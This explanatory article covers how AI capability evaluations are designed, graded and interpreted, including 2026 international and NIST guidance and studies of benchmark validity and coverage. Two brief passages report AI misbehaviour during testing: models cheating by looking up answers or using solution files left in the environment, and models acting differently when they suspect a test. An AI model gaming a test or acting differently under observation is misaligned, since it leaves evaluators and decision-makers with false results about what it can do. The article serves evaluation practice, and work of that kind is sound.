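# How AI capability assessments are run, why the method is unsettled, and what shapes evaluators' choices

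## What a capability assessment consists of

A capability assessment is a test, or a set of tests, of what an AI system can and cannot do. Many authors call it a "capability evaluation". Usually an evaluator gives the system a fixed set of tasks, scores the responses and reports a number, such as the percentage of correct answers. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators share so that they can compare systems. Each question or task in it is called an item. Evaluators can test almost any ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) mentions mathematical reasoning, causal inference, legal reasoning and deception.

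Researchers, companies and regulators run these tests for different reasons. Developers and regulators want to know whether a system is safe to release, while an organisation considering adopting one wants to know whether it can take over a particular job. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) observe in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that both groups use the term "capability evaluations". On the safety side, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers name in advance the capabilities they would find intolerable without safeguards. One such capability is helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers then test whether a model has any of these capabilities and use the results to help decide what to do next. An example from the adopters' side is Propel, a company that makes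 an app for people on food stamps. Its series *Building a SNAP LLM eval* describes building its own test of how well AI models handle questions about the food-stamp programme (SNAP).

The word "evaluation" on its own has an even looser meaning. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviews 52 studies of recommended practice, which use the word for anything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of systemic risk.

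A capability assessment is also different from a study of how an AI system affects the people who use it. Carro and colleagues leave such impact studies out of their framework. In an impact study, researchers typically treat the AI's help as an intervention, much as a clinical trial treats a drug, and compare people who have it with people who do not. In *LLMs in social services*, for instance, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how a chatbot's suggestions affect the accuracy of caseworkers who advise clients on food stamps. A capability assessment would measure the chatbot's own accuracy, which can differ from the caseworkers' accuracy because a caseworker can ignore a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one. Impact studies are rare. Burden and colleagues counted 4 among the more than 125 papers they surveyed, against 72 that used benchmarks, though they picked papers for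 variety, so these are not the shares of the whole field. They attribute the scarcity to the ethical and practical difficulties of experiments on people, and to how quickly new models overtake slow studies.

### The choices behind a score

In an invented example, a public agency wants a language model to answer letters from people with questions about their benefits. It tests two candidates on 200 questions. Model A answers 168 correctly (84%) and model B answers 160 (80%). The agency would naturally buy model A.

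Carro and colleagues divide an assessment into seven elements, and someone at the agency has made a choice at each one, knowingly or not, before those two numbers exist. The framework is descriptive. They compiled it from existing evaluations, kept the terms already in use and did not prescribe an order of steps.

A sensible first step is for the agency to decide which capability it wants to test, and why. Answering benefits letters takes several capabilities, including knowing the rules, applying them to one household's circumstances, noticing that the writer has left out a fact that matters, and explaining the outcome in plain language. Propel faced a similar problem, and treated factual test cases separately from what it called nuanced capabilities. The purpose of the test matters as much. If the agency only wants to find the better of two models, it needs questions on which their performance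 differs. If it wants to know whether either is good enough to use, it also needs a standard to judge them against, because model A could outperform model B and still not be good enough.

The agency next chooses the task, the specific problem used as a proxy for the capability. It decides whether the model will pick from given options or write its own answer, and whether the test will be a single exchange or a longer conversation. Multiple choice is quick and cheap to score, but people who write to a benefits office don't supply a list of possible answers. Suppose the agency asks for a short written reply to one question at a time. This is closer to the job, but the model still can't write back to ask for a missing payslip.

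Then the agency must specify the system it is evaluating more precisely than "Model A". Carro and colleagues ask for the model's name and version and its operational context, meaning its settings, tools, computing budget and whether the evaluator reached it directly or through a finished assistant. The software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps is called its scaffold, and it can matter a great deal. Vals AI tested models on food-stamp questions in *Public Benefits Bench* and concluded that how models use their tools matters more than what they already know, since the rules keep changing. So the agency has to decide whether the models may look up the current handbook, because a model's score without it is weak evidence of how the same model would perform with it.

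The inputs are the questions and the instructions around them. The agency could copy questions from old letters, have staff write them, or have another model generate them. It also has to decide how many to use, and that number varies widely in practice. Of three published evaluations that Carro and colleagues use as examples, one gave its models 10,000 machine-written questions, while another compared seven models on ten programming prompts. The agency's staff wrote all 200 of its questions from the handbook.

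The inputs also include the wording of the agency's instructions, because small changes in wording can move a score. Carro and colleagues cite a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". On that account, a wrong answer does not prove the ability is missing, because the prompt may have failed to bring it out. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a system's best performance. If the agency spent a week tuning its instructions on model A and then reused them for model B, the instructions may account for part of the four-point gap.

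The agency then needs a way to judge the outputs. It needs criteria for deciding, for example, whether a reply that states the right rule but the wrong deadline counts as correct. It also needs a grader, which can be a person, a program or another AI model. Carro and colleagues advise against using a grader model from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to favour their own output. The person who designed the test should not mark the answers either, since they may have expectations about the result. If the agency's grader is from the same family as model A, this bias could explain the eight extra correct answers.

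Measurement turns the judgements into a figure. The agency used accuracy, the share of replies marked correct, which gives every question the same weight. A reply that misstates the office's opening hours lowers the score as much as one that leads a family to miss a month's payment. If the agency had counted only errors that could lose someone money, model B might have ranked first. Measurement also needs a baseline, something to compare the score with. The obvious one is the score of the agency's own clerks on the same 200 questions. Without it, the agency cannot tell whether a model that scores 84% would give the people who write in better or worse answers than they get now.

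The last step is to analyze the results. The agency decides whether to work out how much of an eight-question gap chance alone could produce, whether to look for a pattern in the wrong answers, and what score would be acceptable for this use. An acceptable score can be hard to settle on. On the food-stamp benchmark, the best model in June 2026, Claude Fable 5, answered 71.7% of questions correctly, and Vals AI concluded that no general-purpose model was good enough to trust with guidance on these benefits. The company has since retired the benchmark because performance on it has "saturated". The term is odd here because it normally means that the leading systems score too high for a test to separate them, and the best system still failed on more than a quarter of the questions.

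### Construct, validity, reliability and coverage

The agency cares about its 200 questions only as a measure of skill at answering benefits letters. That skill is the construct, the ability the test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts capabilities, which nobody can measure directly, with a person's height, which a ruler can. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, conclude that a benchmark score is therefore an inference. Anyone who treats 84% as evidence of skill has already assumed a theory of what that skill consists of, usually without writing it down.

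Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The agency's staff wrote the questions from the handbook and may have kept its phrasing. If so, a model could score well by matching phrases, with little ability to apply a rule to a household. The concept of construct validity comes from psychological testing, where researchers check it partly by looking at how scores on different tests correlate. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that results should correlate with those of tests for similar abilities, and only with those. The agency could check this by finding a second, independent test of benefits casework and seeing whether it ranks a range of models in roughly the same order. If the agency's ranking instead matched that of a general vocabulary test, that would be evidence against its test's validity.

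Coverage is how much of the relevant range of abilities or tasks an assessment includes (psychologists call this content validity). Vals AI had policy experts sort its 459 questions into seven phases of a person's dealings with the food-stamp programme. One phase covers questions people have before they apply, which are very different from a question about whether to report a cut in working hours. If nearly all of the agency's 200 questions concern eligibility, the agency will learn almost nothing about how well the AI handles letters from people already enrolled, even if each question is well written.

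External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test, in real use. A test can cover every topic in the agency's post and still have low external validity, because its questions are tidier than real letters, which ramble, ask two things at once and leave out the income figure. Not every evaluator needs this property. Carro and colleagues point out that some researchers deliberately build artificial tasks, as experimental psychologists do, to isolate one ability from everything that normally accompanies it. The agency needs external validity because it wants to know what will happen to its post.

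Reliability, finally, is how consistently repeating the assessment gives the same result. Results can vary because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and graders can disagree. If a second run of the same 200 questions gave model A 81% and model B 82%, the agency would have no ranking to act on. A reliable test can still be a bad one, because a model could score 84% on every run by matching phrases.

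### The 2025 claim and what it rests on

Carro and colleagues explain in their paper's introduction why they built a framework, and one sentence there makes a three-part claim about practitioners and decision-makers. Practitioners are anyone who builds, chooses, runs or interprets assessments, and decision-makers are those who must act on the results, such as a buyer, a product manager, a company's release committee or a regulator.

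The first part is that there is "a lack of clarity" on how to perform capability assessments "both comprehensively and reliably". In the terms above, that is a doubt about coverage and reliability. Carro and colleagues cite *Position Paper* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), which argues that governments need more technical research and talent to govern AI. Its wording is almost identical but refers to evaluations that governments mandate, a narrower subject than capability assessment in general. Reuel and colleagues rely on two earlier papers, by Chang and colleagues and by Kun Zhou and colleagues. The claim is therefore based on one group's reading of the literature. That reading may well be right, but neither Carro's group nor Reuel's set out to measure how far practitioners agree on method.

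The second part is that existing practices are "among the key factors" that shape what practitioners choose to do. This has firmer, separate support. In *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, Kaitlyn Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed and surveyed people working on systems that generate text. Asking practitioners directly is the right way to find out, but the study covered one branch of AI before ChatGPT appeared, and the researchers caution that their respondents do not necessarily represent even that branch.

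Carro and colleagues cite no source for the third part, that these choices "may not align with the informational needs of decision-makers", which is their own hedged inference. The reasoning seems to be that if evaluators pick a test because their colleagues already use it, the result will be useful to their colleagues, but useful to an official only by chance. For example, the agency's director may need to know how often a wrong letter would cost someone money, and a comparison of 84% against 80% does not provide that information. The inference does not necessarily follow, because the tests evaluators use out of habit might also be ones that decision-makers find useful. Decision-makers' needs also differ, since a buyer, a release committee and a regulator do not all need the same information.

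This claim is the motivation for the paper, not one of its findings. Carro and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at an AI governance workshop during ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and its contribution is a framework. Evidence for or against the claim therefore has to come from elsewhere. Each part of the claim also needs its own evidence, because any one could be true while the others are false. Evaluators could agree entirely on method and still choose their tests out of habit, and decision-makers could be poorly served for reasons unrelated to method or habit, such as cost.

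## What evaluators agree on and what they leave open

Three of the four people who wrote the position paper behind Carro and colleagues' "lack of clarity" also contributed to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of unsolved problems that covers testing in more detail. The catalogue makes almost the same remark and then explains what is unclear, so readers can check how much the remark supports.

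Evaluators' main concern is coverage, because nobody has a way to tell when a system has had enough testing. Suppose a developer asks a model 500 times for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure and gets nothing useful. A better prompt might still succeed, so tests of behaviour can set only a lower bound on a model's potential for harm.

Validity is another problem because a result can reflect the test's design more than the model. Reuel and colleagues suggested building small models with a known property and checking whether a test detects it, though this probably wouldn't work for properties that only the most capable models have. They also reported that some risks had no evaluations, and that it was unclear how rigorous a test must be for a given use. Evaluators also lacked best practices for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human involvement.

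This partly supports Carro and colleagues' sentence. It is good evidence that coverage was an unsolved problem in 2024, but weaker evidence about reliability in the sense of getting the same result twice. Reuel and colleagues use the heading "Reliable Evaluations" mainly for questions of coverage and validity, and only their call to check whether evaluation methods are consistent across models and contexts comes close to addressing repeatability. A list of open problems also leaves out what evaluators have settled, so it can't show how much of the method is unclear.

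Official guidance is better evidence of whether evaluators know how to do a capability assessment. There was little of it in 2024, but in 2026 government bodies published several documents on how to test AI models. If evaluators really didn't know how to do an assessment, these bodies would have trouble agreeing on anything specific.

### Eight areas of consensus and five open questions

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network") consists of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since changed its focus to the science of evaluation. Its members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which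 coordinates the Network in 2026, published the results in February. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
- They should report their methods, choices and reasons, so that others can repeat the work.
- They should fit the set-up to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
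- They should check the quality of their results even on a small budget, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did.
- They should describe each evaluation separately in a report, including any elicitation.
- They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
- They should strengthen validity, for example by estimating uncertainty and by using the kind of scaffold that people would use in practice.
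- They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them.

Most of these points are about what to pay attention to, and few evaluators would object to any of them. The agency in the earlier example, which compared two models on 200 questions about benefits, would have had to write down its purpose, estimate its uncertainty and read some of the wrong answers, but it still wouldn't know how many questions to ask. The point about fitting the set-up to the purpose is more substantial because it rules out a single standard set-up for every evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, took part in the discussions, and its *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary".

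Members at the same meeting left five questions open. One is whether evaluators should use risk models, which are theories of how the thing they measure could lead to real-world harm. A risk model ties a test to a concrete scenario, but many tests, such as public benchmarks, are not designed to measure risk. Others include what evaluators should do first when money, people and time are short, how much they should disclose, and how flexible report templates should be.

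The last of the five questions, how to test AI systems rather than models, is probably the most important for anyone buying AI. Members agree that evaluators should test whole systems, but AISI reports that the field has not yet settled on best practice for doing so. The benefits agency will use a model with instructions, access to a handbook and perhaps a clerk who checks the letters, so a test of the model alone would cover only one component.

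By July 2026 three members had published their own answers to some of these questions, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises them. On testing systems, Singapore's institute recommends identifying the relevant risks, building realistic test environments and choosing metrics that cover both the outcome and how the system reached it. On working with scarce resources, France's institute advises evaluators to ask first which decision the work will inform and what result would change the next step, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. Canada's institute argues for disclosing as much as possible while withholding sensitive details.

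These are sensible proposals, but each comes from one institute, and the Network has not adopted them as joint positions. Its guidance from the same month still describes what to prioritise as an open question.

### The July 2026 guidance

That guidance is much more specific than the February list. The Network's *Best Practice* covers automated evaluation of language models, in which a program or another AI model grades the answers. It is written for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models on behalf of others or independently of the developer) and goes through the work in order, from the purpose of the evaluation to the search for bugs.

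An evaluator begins by stating the assessment's purpose and then defines the construct precisely, including what the definition leaves out. If the ability has several components, the evaluator should measure each separately. The evaluator then surveys existing benchmarks to see whether any of them fits, reading test items by hand where possible and checking whether the difficulty is right, whether there are enough items, and whether the questions may be in the model's training data.

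The Network says that scoring should always use the same criteria and graders for every model, but that prompts and settings can differ. The prompt has to stay fixed if the evaluator wants to know how models respond to that particular prompt. But if the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that works badly for one of them is little evidence of that model's ability. This addresses the benefits agency's concern that it may have tuned its instructions for model A and reused them for model B. The agency could reasonably write separate instructions for each model, as long as it marked the answers in the same way.

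The advice on tuning includes numbers. Evaluators should divide their items into three groups that do not overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for getting a feel for how the model behaves;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for improving prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they do not look at until the tuning is finished.

Of the agency's 200 questions, this would leave 40 to 60 for the final result. On 50 questions, the difference between 84% and 80% is two answers, which would be a very poor basis for choosing a supplier. The Network adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items usually matters more. It also recommends calculating how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size (a power analysis), which would almost certainly show that the agency needs more questions.

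Some of the advice concerns faults that evaluators could easily miss. The same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company runs it, for example because one allows shorter inputs, so evaluators should record the provider and compare early results with published scores. They should begin with small runs and keep complete logs. They should also look for cheating, since a model may search for the answers online or find a solution file left in the test environment. Where an AI model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its judgements. The Network also warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards testing abilities that machines can easily score.

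For this type of test, "a lack of clarity" is no longer a fair description. Someone who wants to run an existing question-and-answer benchmark on a language model can now follow written instructions for nearly every step, and institutes from ten governments endorse them. Evaluators who follow all of the guidance may get results that predict real performance much better than the results of those who don't, but the Network presents no experiment measuring the difference.

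### What the guidance leaves out

The scope is narrow. The Network excludes two stages of an assessment altogether: building new tests and interpreting results. It also excludes six kinds of evaluation:

- tests of agents;
- human uplift studies, which measure whether an AI system makes people better at a task than they would be with, say, an internet search;
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its vulnerabilities;
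- expert assessments of whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level;
- propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- "open-world" evaluations, which the Network mentions only as an emerging field.

It refers readers to other groups' work on agents, uplift studies and open-world evaluations. It also notes that many of its practices apply to agents, which raise extra questions about how consistently they perform, how to design the scaffold and how to set up an isolated environment.

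The two missing stages would probably hurt a new evaluator most. The benefits agency found no existing test that matched its letters, so its staff wrote one, but the guidance does not explain how to write a test. It also leaves out interpretation, which includes deciding whether 84% is good enough. A newcomer who followed the guidance could produce a careful, well-documented score on someone else's benchmark and not know what to conclude from it.

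The Network says it chose automated evaluations because they are likely to be among the first that new evaluators run. That is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves the consensus most detailed for the simplest tests. Excluding agents matters more than it would have in 2024, because companies now use AI systems for long tasks that a set of questions can't represent. According to AISI, the members plan to work on further best practices, with particular attention to agents.

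NIST has begun to fill some of the other gaps. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method, released in August, for organisations that want to design assessments around their own goals. This is closer to what the benefits agency needs. On 24 November NIST asked for comments on a draft about uplift studies, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) Both drafts are very recent and come from one government.

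### The NIST draft and its critics

The Network built its guidance on an earlier NIST document, AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations released on 30 January 2026. It came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledged that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Carro and colleagues had written something similar half a year earlier, but NIST has much more experience of running such tests.

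The draft has three parts. The first two, on choosing benchmarks and running the evaluation, largely resemble the Network's advice, which drew on the draft. The third goes further by covering the analysis and reporting of results. It advises evaluators to quantify the uncertainty that comes from randomness in a model's answers and from the choice of questions, since a different selection would have given a different score. NIST proposes statistical models for this in a separate report, AI 800-3. The draft also advises evaluators to share details of the evaluation, consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. It classes a few practices as "emerging", including releasing transcripts and measuring a model's worst-case behaviour.

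In its document on automated benchmarks, NIST asked the public which practices were established and which were still emerging, so it evidently did not regard its own classification as final. It also asked the basic question of when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers who had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, objects that the draft concentrates on accuracy. An accuracy figure doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same 30% of tasks from one that fails on a different 30% each time. The difference matters because an owner can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second. The Princeton researchers ran every task five times and want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the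 draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also want evaluators to reword the instructions, check whether an agent knows when it is likely to fail, and report how bad its failures are.

The other response is from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-society groups. The alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers by race when recommending houses. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) places the highest-stakes decisions at the very beginning, when the evaluator defines what to measure and why. An evaluator who never plans to look for discrimination can miss it even if they do everything else properly. The groups ask NIST to explicitly require tests for discrimination in fields such as housing, lending and employment, and to involve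 legal and compliance staff in designing evaluations. They also want people to review results. In the housing test, manual checks of the raw data found invented information and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed.

In their letters, the Princeton researchers and the civil-society groups both welcome the draft, and neither rejects its advice on how to run a benchmark. They mainly object to what evaluators would measure if they followed it. The researchers want to know how dependably a system works, and the civil-society groups want to know whom it harms. This suggests that people agree more about how to run an evaluation than about what it should measure, but two letters are a small sample. CAISI does not plan to publish the comments it received, so there is no way to tell whether other commenters objected to the procedure itself.

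NIST does not appear to have published a final version of its January draft. The comment period ended on 31 March, and the Network's July guidance still cites the draft. For now, the most detailed official US guidance on automated benchmarks is a voluntary draft.

### Three kinds of unclarity

Carro and colleagues' phrase covers several situations that need different remedies. Sometimes no agreed method exists, or one exists but evaluators don't follow it. Sometimes evaluators understand the options but prefer different ones because they bear different costs or want different things from the result.

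Deciding when to stop testing is still the clearest example of a problem with no agreed method. The Network can tell evaluators how to elicit better performance, but even a more thorough search cannot prove that a model lacks an ability. Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that they are being tested. Evaluators can report when a model writes that it suspects a test, but a model may notice without writing so, and the Network describes measuring this unspoken awareness as an open line of research. The Network is also unsure whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing power count as good practice. More research could help with all of these problems, so the 2025 claim is well supported here.

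Agents are a less clear-cut case. Reuel and colleagues meant literally that best practices were lacking. An evaluator can now consult the NIST draft, which covers agent systems, and several protocols and research papers that the Network refers to. But there is no common standard that would let a reader assume two evaluators had tested an agent in comparable ways.

**A method exists, but evaluators often do not follow it.** People in machine learning have long known the simple rule that evaluators should report results on questions they did not use for tuning. Yet the Network calls breaking this rule "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation". If the benefits agency tuned its instructions on all 200 questions and then reported the score on the same 200, its 84% would partly measure how well the instructions fitted those questions. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues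 described a similar problem with benchmarks for agents, many of which had no adequate set of held-back tasks, so agents became overfitted to the tasks they had.

It is hard to say how widespread this is, because "most common" is the judgement of experienced evaluators and the Network does not give a count. Where it does happen, "a lack of clarity on how to perform these assessments" does not explain it, since the instructions are available and easy to understand. Training, checks by outsiders or a requirement from whoever commissions the test would help more than another paper on method. Cost may also be part of the explanation. Running each task five times, as the Princeton researchers recommend, takes roughly five times as much computing as running it once, and an evaluator with a small budget may skip the repeats despite knowing why they matter.

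**Evaluators disagree because their costs and incentives differ.** One example is how much of a test to publish, which Canada's institute discusses in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for the country's innovation department, ISED. Publishing the questions lets other people repeat the evaluation and find its flaws. It also lets developers train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test then no longer measures how a model handles something new. Withholding a few questions may not be enough, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar practice material. The institute concludes that only withholding a large proportion would reduce the risk substantially, and that third-party evaluators are still debating how much to withhold.

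A better method would not fully resolve that debate, because the parties need different things. A developer wants detailed examples of failures in order to fix them. A government may want to keep questions about weapons from the public, and an academic who doubts the result wants to see everything. ISED acknowledges that evaluators differ in their positions and interests, and that this "necessarily leads to variance in disclosure norms". It proposes giving different audiences different levels of detail. This makes the conflict easier to manage, but someone must still decide who counts as a trusted recipient.

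It is uncertain how many of the other disagreements have the same origin. The Network's summary of the San Diego meeting does not record which participants took which side on risk models or report templates, so it can't show whether companies, governments and independent evaluators divided along the lines of their interests. Polling each group separately about the same practices would be more informative. *Evaluation Cards*, the 2026 review of recommended practice, was meant as a first step towards this. According to the review, its findings were already being used in a Delphi study, which polls experts anonymously over several rounds to see where they come to agree. The review relied on highly cited work and may under-represent newer or marginal views, so the researchers asked a broad group of experts for feedback on its process and results.

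The civil-society groups' complaint about the NIST draft is partly a disagreement of this kind. The alliance had already shown that an evaluator can test a model for racial steering, although the groups say that suitable public benchmarks for housing do not yet exist. A company that sells a housing assistant would have to pay for such a test and might not like the result, while the people the test would protect have no say in how the company designs its evaluation. More technical guidance could make the test cheaper and better, but regulators or customers would have to decide whether the company must run it.

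## Choosing which abilities and tasks to cover

Carro and colleagues doubt that evaluators know how to test AI systems "comprehensively". An evaluator needs a list of everything a test should include before calling it comprehensive, and the people who draw up such lists disagree about what belongs on them. An evaluator could follow the Network's July guidance fully and still be unable to tell what share of a model's abilities the test covered.

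Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They write that there is "no widely accepted taxonomy for capabilities", so policymakers have to piece together a picture from separate benchmarks. The first edition (2025) had already said that nobody keeps a comprehensive and up-to-date index of what AI can do.

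### Competing lists of abilities

Several groups have proposed lists of abilities, usually to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches the full range of human mental abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and call the list a starting point. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also has ten components, equally weighted, but takes them from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built from test results. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps only five broad domains, leaving memory and processing speed to another part of the assessment.

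None of these lists is obviously wrong. Researchers could find out which weights best predict success in a particular job, but other jobs would probably need different weights.

The list used to measure coverage can change the result a great deal. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared the tasks in 43 benchmarks for AI agents with two lists based on a US government database of occupations, one of work domains and one of skills. The tasks covered 56.5% of the work domains and 85.4% of the skills. A critic of these benchmarks could quote the first figure and a company selling an agent could quote the second, though both describe the same tasks. Both figures are generous, because a single matching task is enough for a category to count as covered. Legal work accounts for 0.3% of the benchmark examples and management for 1.4%,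 although Wang and colleagues estimate that 70% and 88% of the work in those fields is digital.

Regulators face the same problem. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) conclude that it is "not feasible to provide a precise list of capabilities" for identifying one. The Commission instead considers whether the model was trained using more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and whether it can generate language, or images or video from text. It calls training compute an imperfect proxy and allows exceptions. For example, a model that meets both criteria but can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose.

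### From an ability to a list of questions

Without an accepted list, evaluators have to make their own. They define the ability, divide it into parts and choose tasks from each part, and they can leave out part of the ability at every step. The best evidence on how well they do this comes from *Measuring what Matters*, a November 2025 review in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences.

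Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only about two in five of all the benchmarks therefore had a written, widely accepted definition. Without a definition, nobody can say what a test has left out. If the benefits agency sets out to measure "skill at answering letters" without saying whether that includes appeals, a critic can't show that the lack of questions about appeals is a flaw. The review, like the Network, therefore recommends that definitions state what they exclude.

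A definition can also cover more than the tasks test. GSM8K is a widely used set of school-level maths word problems, which its makers described as useful for probing a model's informal reasoning. The reviewers consider it generally valid as a test of school maths, but they want a clearer account of how success on it relates to logical reasoning in general.

The next step is to divide the ability into parts. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the makers defined the ability as a combination of several smaller ones, and a single total can hide a complete failure in one of them. If 10 of the agency's 200 questions leave out a fact that the model should ask for, a model that never asks could still score 95%. A wrong answer on GSM8K may come from misreading the problem, faulty reasoning or an arithmetic error, and the score doesn't show which.

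The evaluator then has to choose the tasks. The makers of 12.3% of the benchmarks relied only on convenience sampling, meaning they used material that was easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. This is risky because such material was usually made for a different purpose. The review gives the example of AIME, a maths exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how well it would handle larger ones. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling from a defined set of possible tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

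Few of the papers allowed for chance. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Only 46 of the papers had two reviewers, who agreed moderately well (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But the weaknesses are common enough that a buyer shouldn't assume a published benchmark covers the ability in its title.

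### Searching benchmarks for gaps

Checking this by hand would take a very long time, because the popular benchmarks contain tens of thousands of items. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for this. The user describes a use in ordinary language, such as "writing code in Go" (a programming language). An AI model writes three sample questions to test that use, the tool searches more than 20 benchmark collections for similar items, and a second AI step removes clearly irrelevant ones. A search takes about five seconds.

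To look for gaps, Diddee and colleagues took 20 broad abilities and searched for six variants of each. When they searched for tasks that involve writing a function in Python, an AI judge rated 87% of the retrieved items as relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. In creative writing, it rated 76% as relevant for fantasy stories and 52% for historical fiction. A company that picks a model for its high coding score and then uses it to write Go is relying mostly on evidence about other languages.

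These figures are shares of the items the tool found, so they don't show how many Go questions the benchmarks contain. They also depend on the AI judge, whose ratings matched those of human practitioners only weakly to moderately when compared search by search. The difference between fantasy and historical fiction may therefore not mean much. The difference between Python and Go is much too large to dismiss this way, and an ordinary keyword search showed the same overall pattern.

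### When tests of one ability disagree

Diddee and colleagues also checked whether tests of the same ability rank models the same way. They ran eight models on established benchmarks and then on items their tool had retrieved for the same use. Some rankings stayed similar and others changed completely. On knowledge of Hinduism, the models that ranked highest on a dedicated multiple-choice test ranked near the bottom on the retrieved items.

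The test items largely explain this. One question in the dedicated test is which gods are associated with a flying elephant, while one of the retrieved items requires the model to continue a how-to text on learning about ancient Hinduism. Both concern Hinduism, but they require different skills. Diddee and colleagues found similar mismatches elsewhere. "Solving puzzles" could mean working out which coloured objects lie to the right of a pencil or helping a beginner with a crossword, and some benchmarks test whether a model can state a fact or definition while others test whether it can apply it. The researchers kept only searches whose items human raters had judged at least partly relevant on average, which is a lenient standard. So the experiment is good evidence that two tests with the same label can measure different things, but weaker evidence that two careful tests of one well-defined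 ability would disagree.

A larger study found much more agreement between benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of the same capability mostly ranked the models alike. However, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, so a high score on a reasoning test may reflect general strength more than reasoning in particular. Benchmarks for safety concepts, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often disagreed with each other. Across three of these concepts, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did.

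The two studies' results probably differ partly because of the models they used. Desai and colleagues' models ranged from very small to very large, and across such a range the better models are better at almost everything. Diddee and colleagues compared mid-sized models, which are presumably closer in ability, so changing the task could more easily change their ranking. Someone choosing between two leading models is in a similar position. Gaps in coverage may do little harm when sorting a wide range of models into strong and weak, but they matter much more when the candidates are close or when the buyer needs to know how well one model will do a particular job.

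Desai and colleagues also found that models' accuracy on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. The right answer on BBQ is often that the passage doesn't give enough information, and a model may pick the stereotyped answer instead because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, so a developer who checks coverage by benchmark titles could count bias as covered after measuring mostly something else.

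### Why a failure proves less than a success

If a model writes a correct appeal letter during a test, the evaluator knows it can, provided that it didn't copy the answer or get it right by luck. The evaluator learns much less from a bad letter. Bengio and colleagues explain that performance depends heavily on the particular examples and prompt, so it is difficult to show with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

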